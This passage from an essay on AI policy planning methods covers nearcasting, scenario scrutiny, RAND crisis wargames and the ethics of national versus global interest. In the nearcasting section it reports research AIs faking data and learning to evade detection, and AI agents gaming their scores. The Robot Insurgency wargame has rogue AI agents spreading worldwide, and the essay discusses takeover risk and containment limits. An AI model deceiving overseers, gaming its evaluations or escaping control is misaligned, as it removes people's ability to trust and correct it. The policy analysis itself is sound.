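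Verification equipment is probably the best investment on RAND's list because Co-Development and a Moratorium both need it, and better knowledge of foreign computing power would also help with Deterrence. To avoid going indefinitely without a strategy, a government could decide in advance what evidence would commit it to one, and set a deadline for choosing if that evidence doesn't appear.

### Starting from a world like today's

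Comparing strategies across possible futures requires describing those futures. The writer Holden Karnofsky uses a shortcut he calls nearcasting, which assumes that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like the present one. On his blog, Cold Takes, he compares this to asking where a ship is pointed now before trying to work out where it will end up.

The shortcut replaces many guesses with facts. Planners can consider real companies, current training methods and existing laws, and then ask what would differ if AI came later. It also directs attention to early arrival, when people would have the least time to think. Anyone can repeat the exercise each year to see how the conclusions change as the world does.

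A nearcast for 2040 would probably be badly wrong about which companies matter and who makes the chips. The assumption that the world hardly changes until transformative AI appears also conflicts with itself a little, because it implies that the change is then very sudden. Karnofsky expects a less abrupt transition. People who forget that they assumed a sudden change could mistake a fast takeoff for a finding.

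Karnofsky's story has matched later events fairly well. In it, AI systems doing research fake data to make their algorithms look better, and developers respond by training them not to. Anthropic has since caught its research agents gaming their scores. But in the story, the systems learn not to get caught, and recorded incidents become so rare that managers stop worrying. Real incidents in 2026 were serious enough to interrupt training and stop a release. Either Karnofsky was too pessimistic about detection, or the stage when recorded incidents become rare is still to come.

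### Scenario scrutiny

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes testing a single plan by requiring its supporters to write a plausible story in which the plan makes the world better. At each step, they ask what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting on their actual incentives. Scenario planning, by contrast, explores many futures to prepare for different contingencies.

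A plan for America to beat China to human-level AI isn't a strategy until it includes a choice about what to do with the lead. Suppose America wins by a year, and China responds with a national emergency programme. America might sabotage that programme, sell China access, or simply enjoy faster growth until the lead is gone.

Retraining workers helped in earlier waves of automation, but AI that can do all office work may soon learn the jobs for which people are retraining. Making companies liable for the harm they cause might prevent some careless releases. It wouldn't help much in a scenario where a company two months ahead of a Chinese rival can't tell whether its best model is aligned. The company must then choose between losing its lead and risking an AI takeover, after which there may be no courts to enforce liability. Supporters of liability can fairly reply that they are trying to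 solve a smaller problem, and the AI Futures Project accepts this.

The best evidence for the method is that it changed its inventors' own plan. While drafting the scenario that became *AI 2040*, they wanted America and China to agree to a pause before AI overtook human programmers. They then noticed that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it to the scenario, and gave verification a higher priority in their real policy work. They could easily have overlooked the time needed to develop this technology if they had argued for a treaty only in the abstract.

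A plan can pass the test and still be bad. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before, the whole story has about an 11% chance. It will seem more likely than that, because people judge an event more probable when they can easily picture it. A story also doesn't show which details the plan depends on, so critics may focus on ones that don't matter. The group's remedy is to write several scenarios and prefer policies that would work in many of them.

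One reader objected to the test of incentives because some tariffs and export controls seemed to follow a president's whims more than any national interest. The reader thought a personal insult could change American AI policy without changing anyone's incentives. This is a good reason to include at least one story in which a leader behaves badly for no strategic reason.

### Rehearsing a crisis

Unlike a story, a game lets people other than its writers decide what the characters do. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises simulate a crisis caused by advanced AI and record what the participating experts wish they had. RAND expects American policy on human-level AI to develop mostly through such crises, because the technology's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with them all beforehand. Girven reports that by autumn 2025 the team had run its exercises 52 times, using nine scenarios,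 with a goal of "not prediction but preparedness".

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario. Each lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. They play senior members of the National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits the United States and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, about a week later, investigators find that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents that have no known motive and are spreading through computer systems around the world. The players must advise the President in both turns.

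The players recommended incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI for the attack, so they wanted a way to identify the attacker fast. They also wanted experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, though they weren't sure whether such a team should sit in government or be shared with the AI companies. Their other requests were secure communications, backups for critical infrastructure, and a plan for finding infected systems and shutting them down. Many thought an effective response might be almost impossible by the second turn.

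In another scenario, Two Moonshots, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach human-level AI within a year, and then an American company says it has already done so and asks for government support. In six runs, Predd and colleagues found that players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China. The two groups disagreed about two of RAND's five unknowns, how close the danger is and how valuable a lead would be, and better crisis management would not have settled either question.

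*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) reports on 26 games about economic disruption. In nearly every one, players warned that human-level AI could put whole categories of workers out of a job and overwhelm existing safety nets.

Games are good at exposing missing information and plans, but they are poor evidence of how likely a crisis is. The players in Robot Insurgency concluded that current defences were inadequate against an attack that RAND had designed to be overwhelming. The four runs also involved at most 64 people, whom RAND chose for their experience. People who have spent two hours in an imaginary disaster will naturally ask for more resources.

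Lawson (2026) writes in *The Day After 2* that debates about cybersecurity have treated catastrophe as inevitable for thirty years, and that news reports present the scenario itself as evidence of the threat. He sees the same pattern in AI companies, which now rehearse their own "day after", most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access or power, and are hurrying to brief members of Congress about it. His warning is useful against treating a game as proof of a danger, but a government can still learn from a game that it has no plan for shutting down infected computers.

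### National interest and everyone's interest

RAND's Freedom of Action pursues both American advantage and humanity's survival, which could conflict. If a bid for Dominance had a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected loss would be about 82 million lives, about 3.4 million of them American. A US government that counted only American lives would ignore about 96% of the expected loss.

*The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026) uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between reasons that apply to everyone, such as the badness of suffering, and reasons that depend on a person's role, such as a president's duty to protect Americans. Nagel thought both kinds were legitimate and that reasoning couldn't remove the tension between them. Cibralic applies them in order instead of balancing them. She argues that the risk of catastrophic, irreversible harm to anyone should first limit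 which strategies are permissible, and that leaders may then favour their own citizens when choosing among the strategies that remain.

In the invented example, this rule might exclude racing and leave a choice between preparing and pausing. The rule puts the questions in a sensible order, but it needs a limit on acceptable risk because every strategy, including a pause, has some risk. Scher and colleagues reject a 10% risk of catastrophe, while Häggström thinks most people would refuse even 1%. Countries that agreed on Cibralic's rule could still disagree about which strategies it permits.

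### Futures that nobody has listed

All these methods compare plans only across futures that somebody has thought of. Cold Takes likens planning for AI far beyond human ability to planning for first contact with extraterrestrials, because as far as anyone knows, nothing like such AI has ever existed. The attack in Robot Insurgency was much larger than any real one, but it was still a cyberattack, which people already understand.

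Suppose the government in the example admits a 30% chance that the actual future is missing from its table, and that any plan might score anything from 0 to 100 in that future. The expected value of racing is then between 56 and 86, and that of preparing is between about 48 and 78. The ranges overlap so much that the calculation no longer shows which plan is better.

Planners can rely less on predicting what an AI system will invent if they restrict its chips, its network connections or the number of copies running. These limits have to be in place before the system becomes superhuman, because it might then find a way around them that nobody had thought to block. Slower increases in capability would also help, by exposing some unexpected abilities while the systems were still weak enough to stop.
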